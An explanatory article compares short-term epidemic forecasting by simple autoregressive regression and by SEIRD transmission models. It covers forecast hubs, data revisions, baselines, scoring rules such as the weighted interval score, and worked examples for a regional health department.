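# Forecasting epidemic cases a few weeks ahead: simple regression or an SEIRD model

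## The two kinds of model and what they are asked to forecast

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many people an outbreak will affect in the coming weeks or months. Health services rely on it for decisions they must make before patients arrive, such as how many tests to order or how many nurses to schedule. In a typical case, a regional health department wants to know how many cases it will report over the next two weeks. Its seven-day average was 100 new cases a day two weeks ago, 130 last week and 160 this week.

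Two kinds of model can forecast epidemic cases a few weeks ahead. The first is a short regression, an equation that predicts the next count from the last few. It assumes that the near future will follow from the recent past much as the recent past followed from the weeks before it. The second is a transmission model, which sorts the population into groups, or compartments, and calculates how fast people pass from one to the next. It relies on the modeller having the compartments, rates and starting numbers about right. A widely used version is the SEIRD model, whose compartments are Susceptible, Exposed (infected but not yet infectious), Infectious, Recovered and Dead. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2020) calls the first kind statistical and the second mechanistic, and mentions hybrids of the two.

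Even crude forecasts for the department differ a good deal. If cases stay at 160 a day, it will report 2,240 over the fortnight. If the daily average keeps rising by 30 a week, it will report 2,870. If this week's percentage growth continues, it will report about 3,075.

### From an infection to a reported case

A reported case is an infection that somebody tested, confirmed and published. Many infections are never reported, because the person has no symptoms or does not seek a test, and the share that is reported changes over time. If infections hold steady at 400 a day while the share reported rises from a quarter to a third, reported cases rise from 100 to 133 a day even though the epidemic has not grown. That increase is slightly larger than the department's first weekly rise. The definition of a case also varies from place to place. *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* (Rosenfeld and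 Tibshirani, 2021) reports that some authorities count only laboratory-confirmed infections while others include suspected ones, and that the date on a case may be the day of the test, of the report or occasionally of the first symptoms.

Reports also lag behind infections, because of the incubation period (the days between infection and symptoms) and the wait for a test, a result and publication. If these add up to nine days, everyone whose case the department will report next week is already infected today, while most of the people in the second week's figures have yet to catch the virus. A one-week forecast is therefore largely an estimate of infections that have already happened, and the further ahead the forecast reaches (its horizon), the more it depends on what people do from now on. For the same reason, a lockdown that starts today will not affect the counts for more than a week.

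When each infected person infects more than one other on average, infections tend to grow exponentially, that is, by a steady percentage. This growth is usually measured by its doubling time. The department's cases rose by 30% in the first week, a doubling time of about 18 days, and by 23% in the second, a doubling time of about 23 days. A straight line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart at first. They give 190 and 197 cases a day after one more week, but 280 and 367 after four.

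The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects. Epidemiologists write it R0 when everyone is susceptible and R at any later time. Infections grow while R is above 1. Calculating R from a growth rate also requires the time between one infection and the next, which cannot be determined from case counts alone. Growth of 30% a week means an R of about 1.21 if that time is five days and about 1.45 if it is ten.

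R falls as people become immune, because more of an infected person's contacts cannot catch the disease. With an R0 of 1.25, infections stop growing once a fifth of the population is immune. Over two weeks, the number of susceptible people often falls only slightly. In a region of one million where testing finds a quarter of infections, 160 reported cases a day correspond to 640 infections a day, which would infect less than 1% of the population in two weeks. A wave twenty times as large would infect nearly a fifth, and a regression would reflect the effect of this immunity only once case counts had begun to slow.

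### Forecasts and scenario projections

An analyst's figure of 220 cases a day in two weeks' time may be a forecast, which states what will happen, or a scenario projection, which states what would happen if certain conditions held. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) define forecasts as unconditional predictions and scenario projections as conditional ones, though they acknowledge that both contain assumptions about behaviour and policy. A forecaster who is unsure whether schools will close has to widen the forecast's range to allow for both possibilities. Someone making a scenario projection assumes either that schools are open or that they are closed, usually without giving a probability for either.

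Forecasts and scenario projections have to be checked differently. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) notes that a forecast can be compared directly with the data. A scenario projection can miss because the model was bad or because the conditions it assumed never occurred. Evaluators of the US Scenario Modeling Hub, which has gathered six-month projections from several teams since December 2020, therefore had to judge both the models and the assumptions. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* reports that the assumptions behind the hub's projections held for 22 weeks on average before events, often a new variant, invalidated them.

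The best-known confusion of a projection with a forecast dates from early 2020, when Imperial College London projected that millions would die without social distancing. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* recounts that governments in the US and UK then acted, and the epidemic departed from the projected path. The projection was badly wrong if read as a forecast, but it described only what would happen without social distancing, so the actual outcome did not test it.

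British ministers also failed to grasp the distinction between forecasts and scenario modelling, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recorded, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The Inquiry's own summary used the word "established" for a conditional, modelled estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, a letter to the statistics regulator on the Inquiry's behalf, Connah conceded that the word was too definitive.

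Extrapolations of the current trend are awkward to classify because they look exactly like forecasts. SPI-M-O, the modelling group that served the UK government, published them regularly and told readers that they were not forecasts. Its *Medium-Term Projections* (2021) of 26 May extended the trends in the data up to 24 May. England had relaxed its restrictions on 17 May, but the data lag by two to three weeks and could not yet fully show the effect, so the group asked readers to treat the curves as what might have happened without the recent relaxations. Terms vary. At a workshop summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College used "projection" when present conditions were assumed to continue and "scenario" when they were assumed to change. Both are conditional, and the term "scenario projection" covers both.

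Both regressions and transmission models are used for forecasts and for scenarios. In July 2026, with 2,073 cases recorded in an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers extended three simple curves by six months. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* gives totals of about 2,435, 3,508 and 10,839 cases, depending on whether growth saturates, slows more gradually or continues at its recent pace. These are conditional planning scenarios made without a transmission model. Teams have also entered many transmission models as plain forecasts, with no change in behaviour built in. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 26 models, of which only three assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during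 the weeks ahead.

Scenario projections can also be combined into a forecast by weighting each one by its probability. If the department expects 250 cases a day if schools reopen and 210 if they stay shut, and puts the chance of reopening at 40%, the forecast is 226. Runge and colleagues say this requires scenarios that together span the real uncertainty, and somebody who will commit to the probabilities. People rarely commit to them. Runge and colleagues classified the Scenario Modeling Hub's first 17 rounds by purpose, and none had forecasting as its aim.

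Much of the disagreement over the two kinds of model arises because officials need forecasts for different purposes. A regression may be adequate for predicting the next two weeks' case count, but it has no term for schools, so it can't help an official decide whether to close them. Critics then cite poor short-term forecasts as evidence against a model built to inform that kind of decision.

### Two papers of 1927, and the forecast hubs

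Both traditions go back to papers that the Royal Society published in 1927. In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, Kermack and McKendrick (1927) assumed that everyone starts equally susceptible and that one infection gives complete immunity. They showed that, under these assumptions, an epidemic can end before everyone susceptible has been infected. Each disease has a threshold population density, and the epidemic begins to wane once the number still uninfected falls to about that level. In a small epidemic, the total number infected is roughly twice the excess over the threshold. If the threshold for a town is 1,000 people and 1,100 live there, about 200 will catch the disease and about 900 will not.

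Their general model let infectiousness vary with the time since infection. Modern writers often use their names for the narrower SIR model (Susceptible, Infectious, Removed), which *Compartmental Epidemiological Models* (2026) treats as a special case of the general one. The SIR model's rates are constant. New infections rise with the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number infectious, and a fixed fraction of the infectious recover or die each day. SEIRD adds the exposed stage and counts deaths separately.

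The regression model comes from the work of George Udny Yule, a Cambridge statistician who wanted to explain why the sunspot cycle keeps changing in length and height. He compared the cycle to a pendulum that boys are pelting with peas. Each hit changes the swing from then on, whereas an error in reading the pendulum's position does not. In *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, Yule (1927) first estimated each year's sunspot number as 1.62 times the previous year's, minus the number for the year before that, plus 17. He then saw that this equation assumed more than it needed to, and that it would be better to regress each value on the ones before it. This is an autoregressive model, and the earlier values are its lags. His first equation implied a cycle of about 10 years when the accepted figure was over 11, and he suspected that errors in the observations had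 shrunk the 1.62 coefficient. Errors in case counts can also shrink the coefficients of a regression used to forecast an epidemic.

Yule also reviewed Kermack and McKendrick's manuscript for the Royal Society. According to the society's archive entry, *Referee's report by George Udny Yule* (1927), he recommended publishing it in full but said his report was "not of much value" because the paper was a bit over his head. Stockholm University's *A brief history of time series analysis* describes how time-series regression matured over the following decades, up to the standard textbook by George Box and Gwilym Jenkins in 1970.

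For most of a century nobody had a routine way of comparing the two on the same task. US agencies ran forecasting contests in the 2010s, mainly for influenza, and in 2017 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made flu forecasts part of its normal work. The effort grew much larger during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which added case forecasts that July. Any team could enter with any method, using a common format, and the hub time-stamped every submission so that nobody could change a forecast afterwards. Cramer and colleagues report that by May 2022 it held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, with a median of 30 models forecasting cases each week. The hub included compartmental, statistical and deep-learning models, as well as a baseline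 that repeated the latest value.

Forecasting hubs followed in Europe. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers thirteen teams that forecast cases and deaths in the two countries from October to December 2020. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes a hub for 32 countries that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control started in 2021. The hubs provide most of the direct evidence on which approach forecasts better.

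### What "interpretable" means for each

Advocates of both kinds of model call them interpretable but mean different things by it. Advocates of regression mean that it has few coefficients and anyone can read them. The straight line through the department's last two averages predicts next week's figure as twice this week's minus last week's: 2 × 160 − 130 = 190. This is Yule's first sunspot equation with 2 in place of 1.62 and no constant. Each extra case a day this week raises the forecast by two, and each extra case a day last week lowers it by one. An official can check the sum by hand and see why a backlog of old cases published in one week would distort the forecast. But the coefficients describe a pattern in the counts, not the disease, so an official can't estimate the effect of closing schools by changing them.

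The parameters of a transmission model have a biological meaning. In a basic SIR model, beta is the rate at which infectious people pass on the infection, and gamma is the rate at which they stop being infectious. A gamma of 0.2 a day means that people are infectious for five days on average, which clinicians can confirm or dispute. R0 is beta divided by gamma. An analyst can halve beta to represent a lockdown and see how the projected cases change. In *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, a Google project, Arık, Li and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to set the rates of a compartmental model. They argued that showing how each compartment changes over time makes a forecast credible to epidemiologists and gives policy makers confidence in it.

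A model can follow the data with the wrong parameters. Kermack and McKendrick fitted a curve from their constant-rate model to weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906, and it roughly matched the rise and fall. They then listed five assumptions behind the model, none of which strictly held, including that all susceptible rats on the island had an equal chance of infection. They warned readers against deducing the actual values of the constants. The department's first weekly rise fits an R of 1.21 and an R of 1.45 equally well. A fitted transmission rate can therefore be interpreted biologically only if the durations in the model come from a source other than the case counts, such as studies that trace who infected whom.

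## Choosing the target, the data and the score

A regression and an SEIRD model can be compared fairly only if both forecast the same thing, so the forecaster has to choose the quantity, area, horizon and form of the forecast before building either. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, defined their target precisely enough for another team to reproduce. They forecast new reported cases per 100,000 people per day, averaged over seven days, in 306 US hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties whose residents use the same hospitals. The horizons ran from 7 to 21 days, and each forecast consisted of seven quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below.

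A forecast can look more accurate when it is scored on cumulative cases instead of new cases. Suppose the department has recorded 20,000 cases since the outbreak began, forecasts 160 a day for next week and then reports 230 a day. Its forecast of daily cases was 30% too low, but the same mistake makes its forecast of the running total only 2% too low (21,120 against an actual 21,610). Lynch and Gore (2021), in *Short-Range Forecasting of COVID-19 During Early Onset*, tested seven simple methods on cumulative counts in Virginia, so the methods' errors look small next to those in studies that forecast new cases.

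Counts from small areas are noisy, while totals for large areas can hide a local outbreak. Hospitals also treat patients from outside their own area. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani give the example of Pittsburgh, whose county has 1.2 million people but whose hospitals treat patients from 13 counties with over 4 million. A forecast of the county's own cases would be a poor guide to demand for beds there. Some US forecasters now work at city level, and the Flu MetroCast Hub collected influenza forecasts for metropolitan areas in the 2025–26 season.

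A forecast horizon needs a starting date as well as a length. Teams send their forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub by Wednesday night, and the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* counts horizons from the following Saturday. A forecast at horizon 1 covers the week ending ten days after the deadline. The latest emergency department data available that Wednesday stop at the previous Saturday, so horizon 1 ends two weeks after the last data and horizon 3 ends four weeks after.

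A forecast can be a single number, called a point forecast, or it can include intervals. A manager given only a point forecast of 191 cases a day can't tell whether 240 is likely enough to staff for. An 80% interval of 150 to 240 means a one-in-ten chance that cases exceed 240. The CDC hub asks each team for at least 23 quantiles, enough to build intervals of many widths.

### Why cases mislead, and what the hubs collect

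Wider testing may explain part of the department's 60% rise, from 100 to 160 cases a day. If it lifted rho, the share of infections reported, from 25% to 30% over the fortnight, infections rose by only a third. Testing can also hide growth. A laboratory at full capacity will report a plateau while infections keep climbing, and rho falls when people test at home and don't report the result. Forecasting cases therefore also means forecasting how many people will get tested, and neither a short regression nor a basic SEIRD model has an equation for that.

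Dividing cases by tests often fails to correct for changes in the amount of testing. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani point out that most authorities lump all tests together, whatever the reason for them. People with symptoms test positive far more often than the general population, so the positive share can fall when a region starts screening healthy staff, even if the epidemic is growing. Very few jurisdictions record why each person took the test.

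The US hubs no longer collect case forecasts. In the 2025–26 season the Covid-19 hub required forecasts of weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed Covid-19. Since June 2025 it has also accepted optional forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to Covid-19. The CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* collected the same two quantities for influenza, and the RSV Forecast Hub collects them for respiratory syncytial virus. Admissions remain the target in 2026–27, with the CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* carrying forecasts as of 2 December 2026.

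The CDC's *Behind the Model* explains the preference for admissions. Hospitals report them widely, there are usually enough of them to model (deaths are rarer), and hospitals can respond to a forecast surge by adding staff or delaying elective surgery. But admissions data have gaps. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) listed many states in which fewer than 80% of hospitals were reporting, and the series has a pause in reporting in 2024. Some authorities use "hospitalisations" to mean new admissions, and others use it to mean occupied beds.

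RespiCast, the European hub, forecasts several kinds of indicator. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched it in November 2023 to forecast influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection, which are both counts of patients who see a doctor with certain symptoms, whether or not they are tested. In 2024 ECDC added Covid-19 hospitalisations (*Respicast 2024/25 forecasting season is starting!*), and in May 2026 its list of the hub's models still had separate groups for Covid-19 and the symptom-based indicators. Changes in testing do not directly affect the symptom-based counts, but these counts mix several viruses and depend on how readily people visit a doctor. FluSight instead changed its target, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyses its forecasts of influenza-like illness for the seasons up to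 2019–20 and of hospital admissions from 2021–22.

None of these targets measures infections directly. ECDC tells RespiCast's users that the forecasts reflect the reported data, not necessarily the underlying disease, and advises them to focus more on trends than on absolute numbers. Cases can still give the department earlier warning than hospital admissions, because people usually test positive before they are ill enough for hospital. The department can prepare the data and score the forecasts in much the same way whichever target it chooses.

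### Averages, backlogs and revisions

Many laboratories and offices close at weekends, so daily counts dip and then jump even when transmission is steady. A seven-day average includes each day of the week once, which removes most of this pattern. Forecasting the average is equivalent to forecasting the weekly total, which is seven times as large.

Averaging does not remove the effect of holidays. If a public holiday delays 210 reports by a week, it lowers one weekly average by 30 and raises the next by 30. With a holiday like this in the current week, the department would have seen 130 cases a day both last week and this week, and concluded that growth had stopped. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani suggest that modelling such calendar effects explicitly may work better than averaging.

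An average over the last seven days describes the situation about three days ago. With cases growing by 23% a week, a seven-day average of 160 means that the department is already recording about 175 cases a day. Averages calculated on successive days also overlap. Tuesday's and Wednesday's share six of their seven days, so the change between them comes from the difference between two single days' counts. The department's figures of 100, 130 and 160 are a week apart, so they share no days.

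A backlog can do more damage. Suppose a laboratory publishes 350 old cases on one day this week. The seven-day average rises from 160 to 210, and a straight line through the last two weekly averages forecasts 290 for next week instead of 190. A week later the backlog drops out of the average and cases appear to fall sharply. Moving the old cases back to the days they belong to fixes this, but it takes time. McDonald and colleagues give the example of Charlotte, North Carolina, where a spike in the case rate in autumn 2020 stayed in the published series until a correction on 19 October, which also changed the earlier figures.

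Indicators built from medical claims start incomplete and fill up over the following weeks because insurers receive claims late. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani report that the median gap between the first and final values of many such indicators is over 10%, and that they take about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values. A forecaster with a record of past revisions can estimate the final value from the first one, which is called nowcasting. For instance, if first reports usually contain 90% of the eventual count, dividing by 0.9 gives a reasonable estimate. Corrections to case counts are much more erratic, and a forecaster can seldom anticipate them.

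### Testing on the data of the day

These revisions can make tests on past epidemics unrealistic. A researcher who downloads last year's case counts today gets the corrected series, with backlogs already moved to the right days, a series that forecasters did not have at the time. A realistic test uses vintage data, the counts as they stood on the day of the forecast, to fit the model and make its predictions. Researchers still usually score the forecasts against later, corrected figures, because the aim is to predict what really happened.

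McDonald and colleagues ran their experiments for the second half of 2020 on vintage data, then repeated them on finalised data, which made accuracy look up to 10% better. The ranking of the models also changed. Two models each added an indicator from medical claims to the same regression on past cases. They performed very similarly on finalised data, but on vintage data the one whose indicator needed smaller revisions did better.

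A rolling test repeats the whole forecasting process at each past date. For example, the researcher takes the data that were available on 9 June 2020, fits the model and records its forecast, then does the same for 10 June. McDonald and colleagues did this for every day until 31 December, each time fitting their models to the latest 21 days of data from all 306 regions. Refitting lets the model adapt as the epidemic changes. Splitting the dates at random between fitting and testing would fit the model to data from after the days it has to predict.

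Counting the forecasts in a rolling test overstates how much evidence it provides. From 9 June to 31 December there are 206 forecast dates but only about 29 separate weeks, and cases in neighbouring regions often rise and fall together. The test period also needs to include both rising and falling cases, because McDonald and colleagues found that all their models tended to forecast too low during rises and too high during falls.

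### The baseline

A model's error means little without a comparison to the error of a forecast made without a model. The usual baseline in the hubs uses the latest value as its median for every horizon and bases its intervals on past changes. If the department's latest average is 160, and the average moved by no more than 35 in either direction in 80% of past periods as long as the horizon, the baseline's 80% interval is 125 to 195. Researchers divide a model's average score by the baseline's. If lower scores are better, a ratio below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

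The baseline is hard to beat. The best models in McDonald and colleagues' study improved on it by about 20%, and by only about 10% three weeks ahead. At very short horizons, beating it can be almost impossible. Lynch and Gore forecast each Virginia county's cumulative count one day ahead in March and April 2020. The method with the lowest error, an average of the last three days, had a median error of 0.67 cases, the same as repeating the previous day's total. Many counties had such small counts that the test could hardly distinguish the methods.

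### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the department's average turns out to be 230 cases a day. Forecast A had a median of 191 and an 80% interval of 150 to 240. The flat baseline had a median of 160 and an interval of 125 to 195.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) scores only the point forecast. For n forecasts m of outcomes y, it is

MAPE = (100 ÷ n) × sum of |y − m| ÷ y

Forecast A missed by 39, or 17%, and the baseline by 70, or 30%. Researchers can use percentage errors to compare a county with a state, and Lynch and Gore used the median percentage error for this purpose. But a forecast of two cases when one occurs has an error of 100%, and the percentage error is undefined when the outcome is zero. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) also favours low forecasts. If cases are equally likely to be 100 or 200, a forecast of 150 has an expected error of 37.5%, while a forecast of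 100 has the lowest expected error, 25%.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval:

coverage = number of outcomes inside their intervals ÷ n

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, and for 80% intervals it should be about 80%. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts*, an analysis of two European winters, found the intervals of the hub's combined forecast broadly reliable but, on the whole, too narrow, particularly in some countries. One outcome cannot establish coverage, so Forecast A gets little credit for an interval of 150 to 240 that contained the outcome, 230. A forecaster can also get perfect 80% coverage with useless intervals, by giving zero to a million four times out of five and, the fifth time, an interval that is sure to miss.

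The weighted interval score (WIS) combines accuracy with the width of the intervals. It starts with a score for each interval. If the interval runs from l to u and the outcome has a probability α of falling outside it (0.2 for an 80% interval), then

interval score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × distance of y outside the interval

WIS then averages the miss of the median with the scores of all K intervals:

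WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α ÷ 2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

Forecast A has one interval, which is 90 cases wide and contains the outcome, so its interval score is 90. Its WIS is (½ × 39 + 0.1 × 90) ÷ 1.5 = 19. The baseline's interval is 70 cases wide and the outcome lies 35 above it, so its interval score is 70 + 10 × 35 = 420. Its WIS is (½ × 70 + 0.1 × 420) ÷ 1.5, or about 51.

| Part of the score | Forecast A | Flat baseline |
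|---|---|---|
| Miss of the median | 13.0 | 23.3 |
| Width of the interval | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Outcome outside the interval | 0 | 23.3 |
| WIS | 19.0 | 51.3 |

The baseline gained a little from its narrower interval but lost far more because the outcome fell outside it. The score is what statisticians call proper, meaning that a forecaster can't improve the expected score by stating a range they don't believe. The outcome has a one in ten chance of landing above the upper limit of an honest 80% interval. Lowering that limit by one case reduces the width penalty by one point but adds a ten-point penalty one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. Lowering it further makes the expected score worse.

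Without intervals, WIS equals the absolute error of the median, so it is in units of cases. Its size depends on the version of the formula. McDonald and colleagues use a sum without the final division, which would give 57 and 154 here instead of 19 and 51. The ratio between the two forecasts' scores is the same either way, so researchers should compare ratios rather than raw scores across papers.

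Because WIS is measured in cases, large regions and epidemic peaks dominate its average. Suppose one region reports 5,000 cases a day and another reports 50. Model P forecasts 5,500 and 50, and model Q forecasts 5,400 and 100. Q has the lower average error, 225 against 250, although its forecast for the small region is double the actual number. Some studies therefore take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, usually adding one first to avoid the logarithm of zero. The score then measures errors as ratios, which suits a process that grows by percentages, and P scores much better than Q. A drawback for planners is that the log scale treats a forecast of 20 cases when 10 occur as about as bad as one of 2,000 when 1,000 occur, but only the second leaves many beds empty.

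How scores are averaged can also change a ranking. One of McDonald and colleagues' claims-based models looked no better than the plain regression on average WIS, because its volatile data produced some very bad forecasts. It did better under a geometric mean, which gives extreme scores less weight.

### The Euler study

Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2022), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, tested how well weekly Covid-19 deaths can be forecast from their current rate of change alone. They named their method after Leonhard Euler, whose method for solving differential equations extends the current slope. They compared it with the CDC's ensemble, which combined forecasts from more than 65 research groups, and with the ECDC's equivalent.

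Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher's 2021 preprint gives the formula. The forecast k weeks ahead is this week's deaths plus k times the latest weekly change. Weekly changes are noisy, so they took the change from a smoothed series w, chosen to minimise

sum of (y − w)² + λ × sum of (change in w)²

where y is the reported count and a larger λ makes w flatter. With no smoothing, the method reproduces the department's straight-line forecasts of 190 cases a day next week and 280 in four weeks. With λ = 10, their setting for the first year, and only the department's three averages to work from, the weekly change shrinks from 30 to about 2.7. The forecasts become 163 and 171. The smoothed method is thus much closer to the flat baseline than its name suggests.

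The first comparison ran from June 2020 to June 2021. One week ahead, the Euler forecasts had a total error of 49,925 deaths, compared with 52,885 for the CDC ensemble, and were closer in 61% of weeks. Repeating the latest week's figure gave a total error of 52,660, also slightly lower than the ensemble's. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble's total error was 87,717, about 35% lower than Euler's.

With data up to January 2022, Euler no longer led the CDC ensemble at one week ahead. Its total error was 93,645 against the ensemble's 84,870, and it was closer in only 49% of weeks. At four weeks ahead, it was closer 16% of the time. Against the ECDC ensemble, from May 2021 to January 2022, Euler had a lower total error at one week ahead, 28,769 against 30,942, but was closer in only 36% of forecasts. It must therefore have been slightly worse in most forecasts and much better in a few. The paper's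 discussion section states that the ECDC ensemble had the lower total, which contradicts the figures in its results.

Even the early lead is open to doubt. A year has only about 50 weekly forecasts, and a fair coin would land heads in 61% or more of 50 tosses about one time in seventeen. The smoothing used only counts from before each forecast date, but those counts came from files that the researchers updated in June 2021 and January 2022. If the files contained later corrections, Euler had cleaner data than the ensemble's teams had at the time. Its first-year lead was under 6%, less than the 10% by which finalised data can improve a forecast's score.

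Euler, though simple, probably came close to the ensemble because of the delay between infection and death. Most people who will die next week caught the virus weeks ago, so the trend in deaths cannot change quickly. The "one-week" forecasts were also easier than they sound, since one made on Monday 8 June 2020 covered the week that had begun the day before. Four weeks ahead, an error in the slope has four times the effect it has at one week, and the trend has had more time to change. At that range, the ensemble's teams could benefit from information that Euler ignores, such as case counts and mobility. Cases respond to new infections sooner than deaths do, so a simple extrapolation of cases will probably fail at a shorter range.

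### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

The Euler study in effect tested the ensembles against a second baseline, and the department can do the same with Forecast A. Its WIS of 19 is 63% lower than the flat baseline's. A baseline that extends the straight line, with a median of 190 and an equally wide interval of 155 to 225, would score about 21. Forecast A is only 11% better than that, so most of its apparent skill came from assuming that growth would continue.

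If cases had levelled off at 165 a day, the ranking would have reversed, with the flat baseline scoring 6, the straight line 13 and Forecast A 15. A flat baseline forecasts poorly during steady growth and well on a plateau, so the choice of test period can determine whether a model appears to have skill. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. Better models may explain some of that improvement, but the flat baseline may also have been easier to beat in the second season.

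The baseline's intervals matter as well as its median. McDonald and colleagues built theirs from recent errors, a method that gives narrow intervals after a quiet spell. If the department's flat baseline had an 80% interval of 150 to 170, its WIS for an outcome of 230 would rise from 51 to 65, and every other model would look better by comparison, even with the same forecasts. The department can guard against this by choosing a flat baseline and a straight-line one before the test begins, fixing how much history sets their intervals, and publishing every model's score against both.

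## Building a regression forecast from past cases

A regression forecast is a weighted sum of recent case counts. The forecaster decides which counts go into the sum, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that would have worked best on past data. McDonald and colleagues used three counts for each hospital region: the seven-day average rate today, 7 days ago and 14 days ago. For a given number of days ahead, their equation is

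future rate = c + w0 × rate today + w1 × rate 7 days ago + w2 × rate 14 days ago

The constant c and the three weights are the coefficients. Each day, McDonald and colleagues fitted 105 equations on the pooled 21-day window, one for each combination of 15 horizons (7 to 21 days) and seven quantiles. They left out holiday adjustments, outlier corrections and the effects of public health orders because they wanted a plain model for testing the value of extra data such as insurance claims.

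### Lags and the trend term

The department can work such a sum by hand. Suppose that for one week ahead the weights are 1.6 on this week's average and −0.5 on last week's, with no constant. These are illustrative numbers, not estimates from any study. The forecast is

1.6 × 160 − 0.5 × 130 = 191

The negative weight looks odd, because it means that more cases last week lower the forecast. It makes more sense if the department rewrites the same sum in terms of the latest level and the latest change:

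1.1 × 160 + 0.5 × (160 − 130) = 176 + 15 = 191

The 15 comes from the trend term, which adds half of last week's rise to the forecast. The 176 comes from the level term, which increases the latest count by 10%, so the equation would forecast 176 even if cases had been flat at 160 for a fortnight. A regression can give the level a weight above 1 when cases were growing in most of the data used to fit it.

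Two simpler forecasts also combine the level and the change, but with fixed weights. The flat baseline puts a weight of 1 on the level and 0 on the change, which gives 160. A straight line puts 1 on both and gives 190. Constant percentage growth instead multiplies 160 by last week's ratio, 160 ÷ 130, and gives 197. The regression's forecast of 191 is almost the same as the straight line's at one week, but its weights come from data and will change as the data change.

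A third lag lets the equation respond to growth that is speeding up or slowing down. With weights of 1.5, −0.3 and −0.1 on the department's three averages, the forecast is again 191, because the average rose by 30 in both weeks. If the average two weeks ago had been 120 instead of 100, the weekly rise would have jumped from 10 to 30, and the forecast would be 189. The small negative weight lowers the forecast slightly after a sudden acceleration, part of which is assumed to be noise.

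The third lag may not improve the forecast, and each lag adds a weight to estimate. Delphi, the forecasting group behind much of this work, reports that its state-level models worked well with today's value and the value a week ago, and that adding lags of 14 and 21 days brought no discernible advantage.

Traditional autoregressive models use every lag in a row, but McDonald (2025), in *Forecasting and Advanced Topics*, points out that a forecaster can pick any set, such as 0, 7 and 14 days. Weekly spacing matters because using every day from 0 to 14 would need 15 weights instead of three, and averages on successive days overlap so much that the regression could hardly separate their effects.

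For a rare disease, case counts may need averaging over more than a week. *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions* (2026) describes a regression that forecasts cases in each of eight jurisdictions partly from earlier cases in the others. Its errors were lowest when the researchers averaged the weekly counts over four weeks, and higher with five. The averages were centred, so each included weeks before and after its date. In live use, a forecaster doesn't yet have the weeks after the latest date, where the trend matters most, so four-week averaging may help less.

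### Levels or logs

The regression can use either case counts or their logarithms. Steady percentage growth becomes a straight line in logs, so logs look like the natural choice. *COVID-19 forecasting confirmed cases and deaths* likewise assumes a multiplicative trend. Logs also keep forecasts from going below zero. If the department's average fell from 160 to 100 in a week, a straight line fitted to the counts would forecast 40 for the next week and −20 for the week after. A line fitted to the logs would forecast about 63 and 39.

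When cases are rising, fitting the regression to the logs of case numbers magnifies errors in the data. The laboratory backlog raises this week's average to 210, and a straight line fitted to the case numbers then forecasts 290 for next week, while one fitted to their logs forecasts 339.

In *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide*, Krymova, Béjar and colleagues (2021) extend the latest trend in levels when cases are rising, to avoid overshooting, and in logs when cases are falling, to avoid undershooting. This cautious rule is wrong whenever cases keep growing exponentially, but over one week the error is small (190 against 197 for the department).

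McDonald and colleagues fitted their equations in levels, to rates per 100,000 people. A levels equation can still produce percentage growth, as the level weight of 1.1 does. But regions with high rates have larger errors, so they influence the weights more than regions with low rates do.

### Which data to learn from

The department cannot estimate the weights from its own three averages because they contain only one complete example, in which 100 and then 130 were followed by 160. Weights of 2 and −1 fit this example, as do 1.23 and 0, and 1.6 and −0.5 miss it by only two cases. Waiting for more weeks would help, but by then people may be behaving differently and the early examples may no longer apply.

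Pooling data from many regions gives the regression more examples to fit. With 306 regions and 21 days, McDonald and colleagues had 6,426 examples for each equation. A single region would have given them 21, and because the averages overlap, those 21 cover only about three separate weeks. They needed rates instead of counts because their regions ranged from about 125,000 people to more than 10 million. Pooling also assumes that a given pattern of recent cases leads to the same growth everywhere, so a region that reports late or tests unusually little gets weights that suit the others better.

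A long training window keeps the model from adapting to a change in the epidemic, while a short one makes the fitted weights unstable, as McDonald's 2025 lecture explains. Data from more regions make a shorter window practical. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), a study of one Canadian province, found that more history did not always improve the forecasts, because older data came from periods with different testing and transmission.

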